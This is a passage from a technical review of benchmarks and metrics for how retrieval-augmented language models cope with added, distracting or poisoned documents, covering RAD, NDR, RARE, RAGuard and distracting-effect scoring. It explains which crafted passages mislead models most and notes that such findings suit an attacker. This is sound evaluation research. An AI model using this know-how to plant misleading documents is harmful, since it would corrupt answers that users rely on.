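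A system that ignored its documents and answered from memory would have a RAD score of 100, whatever documents the tester added. The score therefore has to be read alongside how much retrieval improves accuracy. The large Qwen1.5 did use its documents, since retrieval raised its accuracy on Natural Questions from 35.41% to 48.89%.

RAD scores also depend on how answers are marked. Under substring match, a reply that contains the correct answer can count as having survived even if it also gives the distractor's answer, which favours wordy models. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 41.16% under substring match and 39.97% under exact match, so it replied in the few words requested. Orca 2's accuracy fell from 49.34% to 5.57%, so most of its correct replies had extra words around the answer. Reply length could therefore explain part of any difference between the two models' RAD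 scores.

Another problem would arise if someone used RAD on a model that picks its words partly at random. ARA contains the questions a system got right on one run, and some of those are lucky. Imagine that a system always answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly, has an even chance on 200, and always fails on the other 500. On a typical run, it gets 300 + 100 = 400 right. If the tester simply runs those 400 again with nothing added, about 300 + 50 = 350 will be right the second time, for a RAD of 87.5. Accuracy stays at 40%, because about 50 of the questions it missed on the first run now come out right. In general, if the chance of a right answer to question i is sᵢ, the score to expect when nothing has changed is

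RAD with no effect = 100 × (sum of sᵢ²) / (sum of sᵢ)

This equals 100 only if every probability is 0 or 1. Greedy decoding largely avoids the problem, which is one reason Park and Lee used it. Zhang and colleagues used sampled answers, so they had to correct for it. They asked each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, estimated how much change would appear by chance, and subtracted that amount.

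### Small sets and the random control

ARA was very small for some of the unanswerable scores. Park and Lee don't give its size, but their published scores narrow it down. Natural Questions has about 1,155 unanswerable examples, and Mistral abstained correctly on 11.04% of them, or about 127. Among set sizes up to that number, only 67 gives both of Mistral's published scores, with the model still abstaining on 33 questions when given the GenADV passage and on 50 when given the random one. GenADV's filters probably left no usable passage for the missing half. The other models' scores are compatible with a similar proportion, so the filters may have removed about half of these questions.

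A score from so few questions is imprecise. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on N questions is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

For a score near 50, the margin of error is about ±18 points with 30 questions, the minimum that Park and Lee accepted, and ±12 points with Mistral's 67 questions.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used simulated tests to show that the formula itself is unreliable on small sets. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time contained it only 92.5% of the time. The formula does worst near 0 and 100, where its intervals are too narrow or run past the end of the scale. For example, if 29 of 30 answers survived, it would put RAD between 90 and 103. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which stays within the scale and performed well in the simulations. For the same data,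 it gives 83 to 99.

The set of unanswerable examples is small but still enough to show that Mistral is vulnerable on them. Its random and GenADV scores differ by 25 points, or 17 of the 67 questions. Both conditions use the same questions, so the margin of error depends on how many of the same answers were lost in both, which the published scores don't give. With the least favourable overlap, the usual margin for paired results is about ±20 points, so the difference is still above zero but could be anywhere from 5 to 45 points. The scores on answerable questions are much more precise because they are based on many more answers. Gemma's 83.77, for instance, has a margin of two or three points.

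The random passage is the only way to separate the adversarial part of a loss from the effect of adding any text, but it isn't a perfect match for a GenADV passage. It is an extract from Wikipedia that may start or stop mid-sentence, while a GenADV passage is a complete short article written by a language model. A GenADV passage written for a different question would be a fairer control, because it would have the same writer, style and length and differ only in its connection to the question.

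*In RAG We Trust?* shows how much such checks can matter. Its predecessor had ranked three ways of corrupting a passage by the damage they did. The new study withdrew that ranking because one method, which replaced numbers, had delivered the full planned amount of corruption in only 6% of cases, often because there were too few numbers to replace. The new study scores only the corruption that reached the model and includes a control with none. Its "fooled rate" was 0.4% in the control, and 35.7%, 54.0% and 72.0% with one, two and three corrupted passages. Park and Lee added at most one document when they used RAD, so their results do not measure this rise.

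### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a RAD score for a model released in 2025 or 2026. In newer tables, the abbreviation can stand for something else. For example, *Retrieval-augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (2025) uses RAD as the name for a method of making a model's answers more truthful, and the method's scores don't measure robustness to an added document.

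The nearest recent evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.5 and seven other models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. On average, the meaningless text changed GPT-5.5's accuracy by less than one point on each of four test sets, but on the most affected tenth of questions, its chance of a right answer fell by between 4 and 12 points, depending on the test set. GPT-5.4 lost 26 points on the most affected tenth of MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, while its overall accuracy there fell by only 2.1. Mistral Large 3 lost about 50 points on the most affected tenth of three of the four sets. The affected questions were mostly different for each model, so a list of fragile questions made with one model would be of little use for another.

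These figures suggest that newer models can still lose right answers when someone adds text to the prompt, and that the best lose relatively few. But strings of made-up words are closer to the random control than to GenADV, because they contain no rival prizewinner that a model could give as its answer. So these results don't show how GPT-5.5 would respond to the passage about Jesse Douglas and the Fields Medal.

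## Other measures of what extra documents do

RAD counts the right answers that a system already reading five documents loses when someone adds a sixth. An operator must first decide whether to use retrieval, how many documents to pass to the generator, and in what order. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure for each decision. The revised version of the paper covers models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

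### Retrieval or none, more documents, another order

Let f(q, k, o) be the score of the answer to question q when the model reads k documents in order o. For most tasks, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without retrieval, the score is f(q, 0).

The no-degradation rate (NDR) is the share of runs with retrieval that score at least as well as the run without it:

NDR = (1/Z) Σ 1[f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)]

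The sum runs over every question, number of documents and order. Z is the number of terms, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Retrieval size robustness (RSR) compares each number of documents with all the smaller numbers. If the sizes in rising order are k₁, k₂ and so on, then

RSR = (1/Z) Σ 1[f(q, kᵢ, o) ≥ f(q, kⱼ, o) for every j < i]

The sum leaves out k₁, which has no smaller size to compare with.

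Retrieval order robustness (ROR) uses σ, the standard deviation of the scores that one question gets when the same k documents appear in different orders:

ROR = (1/Z) Σ (1 − 2σ)

For scores between 0 and 1, σ can't exceed 0.5, so doubling it keeps ROR between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with 0, 5 and 25 documents but wrongly with 10. Two of the three runs with retrieval are as good as the run without it, so NDR is 2/3. For RSR, the run with 10 documents fails because the model was right with 5, and the run with 25 passes, so RSR is 1/2. If three orders of the same documents score 1, 1 and 0, their mean is 2/3 and σ is √(2/9), or about 0.471, so ROR is about 0.06.

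With three orders and right-or-wrong marking, a question can score only 1 or 0.06 at a given size. ROR is then little more than a count of how often the order changed the outcome, and an average of 75% would mean that the order changed it in about 27% of cases.

NDR has a floor because an answer that was already wrong can't get worse. If a model answers 40% of the questions correctly from memory, its NDR can't fall below 60%, even if retrieval makes all of those answers wrong. An NDR of 85% would mean that retrieval made 37.5% of them wrong on average. RAD has no such floor because it leaves out the questions that the system got wrong to begin with.

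RSR can be harsh as well as lenient. A model that is right with 5 documents and wrong at the five larger sizes scores 0 on that question, while a model that is wrong at all six sizes scores 1. Cao and colleagues also tried a softer version based on Kendall's τ, a statistic that compares how often performance rises between pairs of sizes with how often it falls. This version gave higher scores but ranked the models in the same order. The printed formula is very unlikely to have produced those scores, since it gives only 0.5 to a model that is right at every size. The actual calculation presumably gave ties more credit.

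Because a model that is always wrong looks perfectly steady, they added performance-weighted robustness (PWR):

PWR = (NDR × RSR × ROR)^(1/3) × average task score

Under the combined score, a model that is always wrong now gets 0. But the score can hide the choice between a steadier model and a more accurate one. A model with a robustness of 0.95 and an accuracy of 50% scores about 0.47, and so does a model with a robustness of 0.79 and an accuracy of 60%.

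### Eleven models on ordinary search results

Cao and colleagues used 1,891 questions from five datasets: 500 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions need facts from several passages) and MS MARCO (real Bing queries), 200 customer-support questions from WixQA, and 191 scientific claims to verify from SciFact-Open. They retrieved 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 documents with either BM25 or a dense retriever, and presented them in the retriever's order, in reverse, or in an order chosen by a second ranking model. Each model therefore answered each question 36 times with retrieval and once without.

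All eleven models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families, scored above 75% on all three measures over the whole benchmark. GPT-5 was usually the steadiest on short answers, although the cheaper GPT-5-mini beat it on MS MARCO. The collections held Wikipedia, research abstracts, help pages and similar text, with no planted documents. The result is therefore reassuring for an operator with a trustworthy collection, but it is little evidence of how the models would do with a collection that strangers can edit.

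If GPT-5 had always kept its best answer so far as the list of documents grew, its average score would have been 8 points higher. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 would have gained 15 points in the same way. These gains are upper limits, because choosing the best answer requires the answer key.

The harm a longer list can do is clearer in an older and much smaller model, flan-t5-base. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) tested it with two to five passages. The share of questions for which the retriever found the right source rose from 72.6% to 83.4%, but the F1 score of the answers peaked at 0.540 with three passages and fell to 0.426 with five. By then the prompts had nearly reached the model's 512-token limit, so the loss would probably be much smaller with a modern model.

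The eleven newer models were least robust when giving long answers. On a sample of 50 WixQA questions, RSR was about 0.47, whether Cao and colleagues counted the word pairs an answer shared with the reference answer or had language models count the facts it covered. Cao and colleagues attributed this to the variability of long answers, which increases with longer lists of documents.

The way the measure treats fractional scores probably adds to the problem. Short answers are right or wrong, so most comparisons between sizes are ties, and a tie counts as robust. A long answer gets a fractional score, and a drop from 0.62 to 0.61 counts as a failure. If the scores at six sizes varied purely at random without ties, the chance that the i-th score is the highest so far would be 1/i, and RSR would average

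(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) / 5 = 0.29

The models did better than that, but 0.47 on WixQA isn't directly comparable with scores on the short-answer sets.

Most of these models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. When Cao and colleagues turned this off or set it to the minimum, the Qwen and GPT models lost more accuracy and robustness than the other families. The loss on HotpotQA is unsurprising because its questions require combining facts, but the same models also became less robust on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, where one good passage is usually enough. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money can't assume that scores measured with reasoning on still apply.

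How the documents reached the model also mattered. Claude models did better when the documents came from a search tool than when they were in the user's message. Qwen and GPT models did worse when they could decide whether to call the tool. GPT-5 called it only 33% of the time, compared with over 99% for Claude and Gemini. In another variant, the prompt included the model's earlier answer from memory. This generally made the results slightly steadier but lowered the best accuracy of every model outside the Claude family, presumably because the models tended to keep their first answer.

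### Altered questions and documents

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) changed the inputs in *RARE* (Retrieval-Aware Robustness Evaluation), a benchmark of 48,322 questions about company filings, OECD economic surveys and reports on American housing programmes. A typical question concerns Luxembourg's inflation rate in 2023. Language models extracted facts from the documents, wrote questions from them and filtered out the bad questions, so the benchmark can grow as new reports appear.

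Each question had variants with typing errors, changed words, different grammar or irrelevant additions. The correct document had two altered versions. One had the answer removed but otherwise read the same, and the other was translated into another language and back, which changed the wording but kept the answer. The models also received real search results, the top three from each of three retrievers.

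Each RARE score is an average of verdicts, where f is 1 for a robust reply and 0 for any other. For a set Q of question variants and a set D of documents,

overall robustness = (1 / (|Q| × |D|)) Σ Σ f(reply to q′ given d′)

Query robustness keeps the correct document and varies only the question. Document robustness keeps the original question and varies the document. Retrieval robustness combines the original question with the real search results.

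The verdict depends on whether the model can answer the question without documents. If it can, it has to give the right answer whatever document it is given. If it can't, it has to answer when the document contains the answer and otherwise reply that there is no such information.

The table gives the scores in per cent, with the highest overall score first.

| Model | Document | Query | Retrieval | Overall |
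|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 60.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.9 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.6 | 62.7 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.8 | 64.5 | 57.6 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.6 | 57.5 | 58.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 36.3 | 56.3 | 56.7 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 54.9 | 33.7 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39.5 | 61.2 | 35.1 | 42.2 |

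Document robustness was the weak point of seven of the nine models in Zeng and colleagues' figures, although they say it was the weak point of every model. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, did worst on real search results. Larger models were not reliably better, since Qwen3 14B did better than Qwen3 32B. Models did best on company filings and worst on the economic surveys. Questions that needed several facts were generally harder than those that needed one.

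The instructions probably lowered the document scores. The prompt instructs the model to answer strictly from the documents and to reply "no such info" if they don't help. But the scoring rules require a model that can answer from memory to do so even when the document lacks the answer, so a model that follows the prompt fails on those questions. This penalty should be largest for models that can answer the most questions from memory, and it may be one reason GPT-4.1 scored below the far smaller Qwen3 4B on documents.

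Researchers disagree about what a system should do when its documents are useless. Park and Lee wanted it to abstain. In *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024) wanted it to answer from memory, arguing that abstaining wastes what the model has learned. A legal service that has to cite a source would prefer Park and Lee's rule, while a general chatbot might do better answering from memory. The same behaviour can therefore score well on one benchmark and badly on another.

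RARE scores also can't be compared with the 75% that Cao and colleagues reported, because a model that fails on the clean, correct document loses points on RARE, while a consistent failure doesn't lower its RSR or ROR. RARE's marking also has a weakness on financial questions. It counts a reply as correct if the reply's vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of the right answer, so a percentage with one wrong digit might well pass.

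RARE's main gap for studying attacks is that neither altered document states a false answer. One lacks the answer and the other still contains the right one, so RARE measures how models handle missing or reworded evidence. A false answer can appear only by chance, in the real search results.

### Reddit posts about political claims

In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for misleading text that people had already written. Their benchmark, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates between 2000 and 2024, each with a true or false verdict from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. They collected 16,331 documents from Reddit as evidence.

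GPT-4 then judged each claim with a single document as context. The document counted as supporting if GPT-4 reached the right verdict, misleading if it reached the wrong one, and unrelated if it considered the document irrelevant. By this method, 16.4% of the documents were supporting, 11.1% misleading and 72.5% unrelated.

Without any documents, the eight models in the test judged between 56.87% and 74.51% of the claims correctly, with Claude 3.5 the best. About half of the claims are true, so guessing would give roughly 50%. Every system did worse with potentially misleading material from Reddit than with no retrieval. Human annotators consistently did better than the systems.

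The test on misleading documents uses documents labelled misleading because GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict while reading them. The labelling procedure doesn't check whether GPT-4 would have been right without the document, so some of these documents may be harmless text attached to a difficult claim. A comparison with the no-retrieval score is therefore fair only if it covers the same claims. Searching the whole collection is a better test in this respect because the labels don't affect which documents the system reads.

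RAGuard and the study by Cao and colleagues both used text not fabricated for the experiment, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether retrieval is safe. The most likely reason seems to be that their text came from different sources. Cao and colleagues used Wikipedia and help pages, which are mostly accurate, while RAGuard used Reddit, where users argue for their opinions, often about claims chosen because they were contentious. RAGuard's models may also have seen PolitiFact's verdicts in training, which would make it unusually hard for retrieval to improve on their answers from memory.

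Retrieval can also do harm on neutral subjects. Shen and colleagues gave seven models from 2023, including GPT-4, one distracting passage from the top ten search results. All seven scored lower than they did with no passage, although the loss was usually much smaller than the gain from a gold passage. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more vulnerable than the open models, particularly on questions of common knowledge, where a model that answers well from memory has the most accuracy to lose.

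### Can random documents help?

Park and Lee (2024) found that even a random passage made their models miss some questions they otherwise answered correctly. By contrast, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that random documents could raise accuracy by up to 35%.

That figure is a relative gain. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters answered 18.66% of Natural Questions correctly from four retrieved documents, and 25.30% when 15 random Wikipedia passages came before them, a gain of about 7 percentage points. Random Reddit posts and strings of random words both worked slightly better than the Wikipedia passages. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that extra text might stop the model's attention from narrowing too far, but left the explanation open.

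The gain depended on the number and position of the added documents. In a separate experiment, the models received the gold passage with random documents around it. When the gold passage was next to the question, adding one random document lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.42% to 48.62%, while adding 14 raised it to 58.59%. When the gold passage was at the far end, adding 14 lowered it to 35.27%. MPT's accuracy rose in almost every arrangement, and Falcon's fell in all of them.

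The findings for a single random document conflict less than the headline suggests. Park and Lee found a loss when they added one passage, as did Cuconasu and colleagues when they added one to Llama 2's gold passage. The measures also differ, since accuracy rises when a new document corrects a wrong answer, while RAD ignores such corrections.

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original gains and then changed the set-up. The original set-up asked for an answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), offered "NO-RES" as the reply when the documents lacked the answer, and cut replies off after 15 tokens. It also left out the chat format these models were trained on. The revised set-up used that format, dropped the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option, and allowed replies of up to 100 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the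 gold passage next to the question.

| Model | Original prompt, gold passage only | Original prompt, 14 random added | Revised prompt, gold passage only | Revised prompt, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.91 | 61.03 | 81.31 | 78.93 |
| Llama 3 | 14.62 | 67.93 | 87.03 | 85.08 |
| Mistral | 75.86 | 72.37 | 85.66 | 84.36 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.26 | 68.62 | 85.73 | 83.16 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.55 | 52.27 | 87.06 | 86.83 |

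Under the original prompt, Llama 3 scored 53 points higher with random documents because they happened to make it return placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, less often. With the gold passage alone, 73.6% of its replies contained such text, and almost none of those replies contained the answer. Under the revised prompt, every model scored 0.2 to 2.6 points lower with 14 random documents than with none.

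The effect persisted for Qwen2.5 under a third prompt, which let the model say that it was unsure. Qwen2.5 rose from 76.13% to 78.35%, while the other four models stayed level or fell.

Cuconasu and colleagues had compressed their models to 4-bit precision to save memory, and Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that this did not cause the gain. Their figures support this conclusion for MPT, which gained at either precision. But in that comparison, the uncompressed Llama 2 scored 60.89% with the gold passage alone and at most 53.58% with random documents, so compression may have contributed to its original gain.

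They also tried the revised prompts only with the gold passage present. The 35% gain came from ordinary search results, which often lack a gold passage, and neither study measured it with the looser prompts. Zhang and colleagues also saw a gain in one Gemini model after adding made-up words, which is another reason not to dismiss the effect altogether.

Some studies that report worse answers replaced documents instead of adding them. Muthyam swapped each retrieved passage for a random one with 10%, 20% or 30% probability, and answers got steadily worse as the probability rose. A swap can remove the gold passage, so the decline reflects both irrelevant text and missing evidence.

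Operators have no good reason, based on this evidence, to pad prompts with random text. The gains in the original study came mostly from a prompt under which the models already did badly, and fixing that prompt raised Llama 2's accuracy by 20 points without any extra documents. Distracting passages lowered accuracy in both the original study and the reproduction. In both, adding one distracting passage next to the gold passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56% to 43%.

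### Which measures would reveal an attack

If a poisoned passage ranks first for a question and the generator gives the attacker's answer at every list size and in every order, the score is always 0, so RSR and ROR are both 1. NDR is also 1 if the model couldn't have answered from memory. The most successful attack would therefore leave all three measures at their maximum, while one that worked only at some sizes or in some positions would lower them. PWR would fall because it includes the task score. Tests of an attack that use these measures should also compare plain accuracy on a clean and a poisoned collection.

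The table also includes ASR and the distracting effect, which is the probability that a model answers from an irrelevant passage when it was told to abstain.

| Measure | What a tester learns | Conditioned on | Does it detect a deliberate attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | How many right answers survive one added document | Questions the system got right with its usual documents | Yes, if the tester adds the attack passage and compares it with a random one |
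| ASR | How often the system gives the attacker's answer | Target questions and answers | Yes, but it misses attacks that cause some other wrong answer |
| NDR | Whether retrieval does worse than no retrieval | The model's own result without documents | Only on questions the model can answer from memory |
| RSR | Whether a longer list does harm | Results with shorter lists | Only if the attack fails at some smaller size |
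| ROR | Whether the order changes the result | The same documents in other orders | Only if the attack depends on position |
| PWR | Whether a model is both steady and accurate | No subset; it covers all questions | Indirectly, through a lower task score |
| RARE scores | Whether replies stay correct when questions or documents change | What the model knows, and whether the document has the answer | No, because its altered documents contain no planted false answer |
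| RAGuard accuracy | Whether existing misleading posts lower accuracy | Political claims and, in one test, documents that misled GPT-4 | No, but it shows how vulnerable a system is to misleading text |
| Distracting effect | How strongly one passage draws a wrong answer | Irrelevant passages and an instruction to abstain | It can score an attacker's distracting passage, but can't tell it from an accidental one |

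## Which passages mislead a model most

Studies of RAG usually divide irrelevant passages into random and distracting ones. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) instead scored how distracting each passage is from 0 to 1, which let them compare passages that are all on the right topic. Their results suggest that GenADV writes one of the less distracting kinds of passage.

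### A score for a single passage

To score a passage, the tester gives the model a question and one passage that doesn't contain the answer. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passage and not from its own knowledge, and to write NO-RESPONSE if the answer isn't there. For question q and passage p, the distracting effect is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model gives NO-RESPONSE a probability of 0.9, the passage scores 0.1. The tester needs only the probability of the first token of NO-RESPONSE, so the model doesn't have to write an answer, and scoring thousands of passages takes little compute.

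The score measures the effect of this passage alone, since the prompt contains no other document. RAD can't isolate that effect because its prompt also contains five other documents.

The score counts every reply other than NO-RESPONSE as a distraction, even a correct answer from memory or a refusal in different words. Scores from Falcon 3 3B, a small model that often failed to follow the instruction to abstain, were heavily skewed towards 1. Amiraz and colleagues therefore treat the score as a way to rank passages for the same question, since a model that can answer from memory should be equally likely to do so whichever passage it reads. However, they also apply fixed limits across questions, calling a passage hard if it scores above 0.8 and weak if it scores below 0.2.

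A passage that simply states a wrong answer would also score high. Amiraz and colleagues exclude passages that contain or imply the correct answer, but not passages that state a wrong one. A model that repeats the wrong answer has followed its instructions, so the high score doesn't mean it misread the passage.

### Retrieved and generated distractors

Amiraz and colleagues took 4,700 questions from Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and collected distracting passages for each one. They found some of these passages by searching Wikipedia with an ordinary dense retriever and taking the highest-ranked passage that didn't contain the answer, both before and after a second model reranked the top 20.

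They also built an "answer-skewed" retriever, which looks for passages related to the question but not to its answer. If E_Q(q) is the vector for the question and E_D(a) the vector for the answer, it searches with

E(q, a) = E_Q(q) − λE_D(a)

With a dot-product score, a passage d then receives E_Q(q)·E_D(d) − λE_D(a)·E_D(d), which is its usual score minus λ times its similarity to the answer. A second version subtracts only the part of the question's vector that points in the direction of the answer:

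E(q, a) = E_Q(q) − λ [E_Q(q)·E_D(a) / ‖E_D(a)‖²] E_D(a)

The two versions gave similar results, and Amiraz and colleagues chose the simpler one, with λ = 1. At λ = 0.5 it returned almost the same passages as the ordinary retriever, and at λ = 2 the passages were so far off topic that their average distracting effect was only 0.08.

Finally, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of passage.

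| Type | What the passage contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Facts close to the question that don't answer it | Asked when Abraham Lincoln was born: his son Robert was born on August 1, 1843 |
| Hypothetical | Another situation, in which the answer is different | Asked for the traditional fifth-anniversary gift: couples in ancient Rome went on a week-long hunting trip |
| Negation | A wrong answer together with a denial | It is a common misconception that students pay no tax on earnings |
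| Modal statement | A wrong answer presented as uncertain | The pyramids may have been built with a sloping embankment around them |

Among the generated types, modal statements had the highest average distracting effect and related-topic passages the lowest. Passages from the ordinary retriever were among the most distracting on every question set, and reranking made them more distracting. The answer-skewed retriever found weaker distractors on average, but it sometimes found a strong one that the other methods missed. For about 48% of questions, some other method produced a more distracting passage than the reranked ordinary retriever.

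Higher-ranked irrelevant passages were also more distracting than lower-ranked ones. Amiraz and colleagues argue that a passage that misleads the retriever tends to mislead the generator too. A better retriever returns fewer irrelevant passages, but those it does return may be more distracting.

One of the hardest distractors was a true passage from Wikipedia. The question was when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the answer is April 2005. The passage described a later dubbed version, which began on the same channel on September 29, 2007. It scored 1.0 on all seven models in the study. Llama 3.2 3B gave the 2007 date even when it was also given the gold passage.

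The types of generated passage overlap. For a question about which film features the song "On the Road Again", the modal passage named *Smokey and the Bandit II* but called this a misconception, so it was also a negation. Falcon 3 3B still gave that film as its answer. A negation passage about the poem "Roses are red" denied that Shakespeare, Byron or Chaucer wrote it, but traced similar verses to the French poet Pierre de Ronsard. Llama 3.1 8B answered with Ronsard, whom the passage had not ruled out. So a high score for a negation passage doesn't always mean the model overlooked the word "not".

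Distracting effects correlated strongly across the models, so Amiraz and colleagues conclude that distraction is largely a property of the passage. This holds for the ranking of passages but much less for the size of the effect. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage, for example, scored 1.0 on Qwen2.5 3B, 0.31 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.04 on Llama 3.3 70B. A tester could use a small model to find likely distractors for another model, but would still have to measure their effect on that model.

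### A distractor beside the gold passage

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether the scores predict real errors by giving each model the gold passage from Natural Questions together with a weak or a hard distractor. They averaged the results over both orders of the two passages. All figures except those in the last column are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Gold passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Points lost to the hard one |
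|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

When the prompt also contained the correct answer, hard distractors caused more errors than weak ones on every model, so the score predicts errors in that setting too. Larger models lost fewer points, but even the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost nearly 6.

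### How hard a test GenADV is

Amiraz and colleagues did not test GenADV, but its passages look most like their related-topic type. The Fields Medal passage, for example, fails to answer its question in much the same way as the passage about the birth date of Lincoln's son. Their related-topic passage for "On the Road Again", which listed films that featured other Willie Nelson songs, scored between 0 and 0.03 on six of the seven models.

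GenADV is therefore probably a fairly easy test, and a good RAD score under it is weak evidence of robustness to harder distractors. The *One Piece* passage names the same show and channel as the question and differs only in which broadcast it describes. GenADV's entity swap and similarity limit would rarely allow such a passage. GenADV is also designed to avoid passages that name a wrong answer to the question itself, as modal statements and negations do.

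This need not contradict Park and Lee's results, in which GenADV did more harm than the sixth-ranked retrieved passage on every model, because the two studies chose their retrieved passages differently. Park and Lee's sixth-ranked passage could contain the right answer, while Amiraz and colleagues removed all such passages and kept the highest-ranked one left. The sixth passage also came from further down the list, where distractors are weaker.

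A tester who wants a harder version of RAD could generate several types of passage for each question, score each passage's distracting effect, and add the highest-scoring one. The scores should come from a single reference model, so that every system is tested on the same passages.

### Training on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on their passages. They paired 800 questions from Natural Questions with five passages each. Half of the "hard" training examples had one relevant passage and four strong distractors, and the other half had five strong distractors. The model had to produce the correct answer either way, so it had to rely on memory when all five passages were distractors.

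On test questions whose passages lacked the answer, this training beat the best alternative (ordinary search results, reranked results or no training) by 5.3 to 16.1 points for the smaller model and 3.6 to 11.0 points for the larger one. On questions whose passages contained the answer, the larger model scored slightly below the best alternative, by 3.4 points on Natural Questions, 3.9 on PopQA and under one point on the other two sets.

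The overall gains depend on the mix of test questions, a third of which came with hard distractors. On the Natural Questions examples with ordinary search results, the larger model scored 51.8% after training on hard distractors and 54.9% after training on ordinary results. On the examples with hard distractors, it scored 47.6% and 39.1%, respectively. An operator whose collection rarely produces hard distractors might therefore lose accuracy by training on them, at least on questions like these. On TriviaQA, however, the smaller model did better after training on hard distractors, even with ordinary search results.

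Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern with older models. Training on gold passages alone made models more vulnerable to distractors. When distracting passages made up half of the training examples, models often did as well with a distractor as with no retrieval, except on questions that needed several reasoning steps or came from a longer conversation.

Both kinds of training teach a model to answer from memory when its documents are useless, which the distracting effect would count against it.

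### Relevance counts for more than credibility

When documents disagree, a careful reader considers who wrote them and what evidence they offer. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested whether models do the same. They collected web pages on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no". After testing each paragraph against at least five opponents, in both orders, they calculated its win rate:

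WR(p, q) = share of trials in which the model's answer to q agrees with paragraph p

The models were GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models, including Llama 2. For every model except GPT-4, the win rate rose strongly with the similarity between the paragraph's vector and the question's. Reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary made no difference.

Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it, compared with a control edit that only thanked the reader. Edits that tied the paragraph more closely to the question raised the win rate substantially. One of these edits only added a line at the top stating which question the text was about, so it gave the reader no new evidence.

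Some preference for relevance is sensible, since a paragraph that addresses the question directly deserves more weight than one that only touches on it. One of the other edits added a sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious, so part of that edit's effect may have come from clarity. Because the test removed web addresses and publication dates, the models had to judge credibility from the wording alone. A system that shows the generator where each document came from might do better.

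*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models used unreliable evidence in their answers without lowering their confidence accordingly.

These findings are convenient for an attacker because a passage written for the exact question is more likely both to reach the generator and to mislead it, and fake references do little to help.

### What the model already believes

Whether a passage misleads a model also depends on the model's parametric knowledge. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked eight models questions without documents and had each write a passage supporting its own answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. They kept only questions where each passage supported its intended answer and the model repeated its original answer after reading its own passage.

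Models mostly ignored false passages made by swapping the name in a passage they had written themselves. One such passage called London the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there, and ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. But the models usually accepted false passages that ChatGPT wrote from scratch, because these lack the contradictions left by a swap, where the surrounding details still point to the original answer. In a pilot with 1,000 examples, false passages by GPT-4, a stronger model, were no more persuasive than ChatGPT's.

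The models resisted much more when another passage supported what they already believed. Xie and colleagues measured this with the memorisation ratio,

M = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

where f_m is how often the model gave its original answer and f_c how often it gave the opposing one. The table shows the ratio on PopQA, in per cent, for different numbers of supporting passages.

| Supporting passages out of all passages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
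|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 34.6 | 21.6 |
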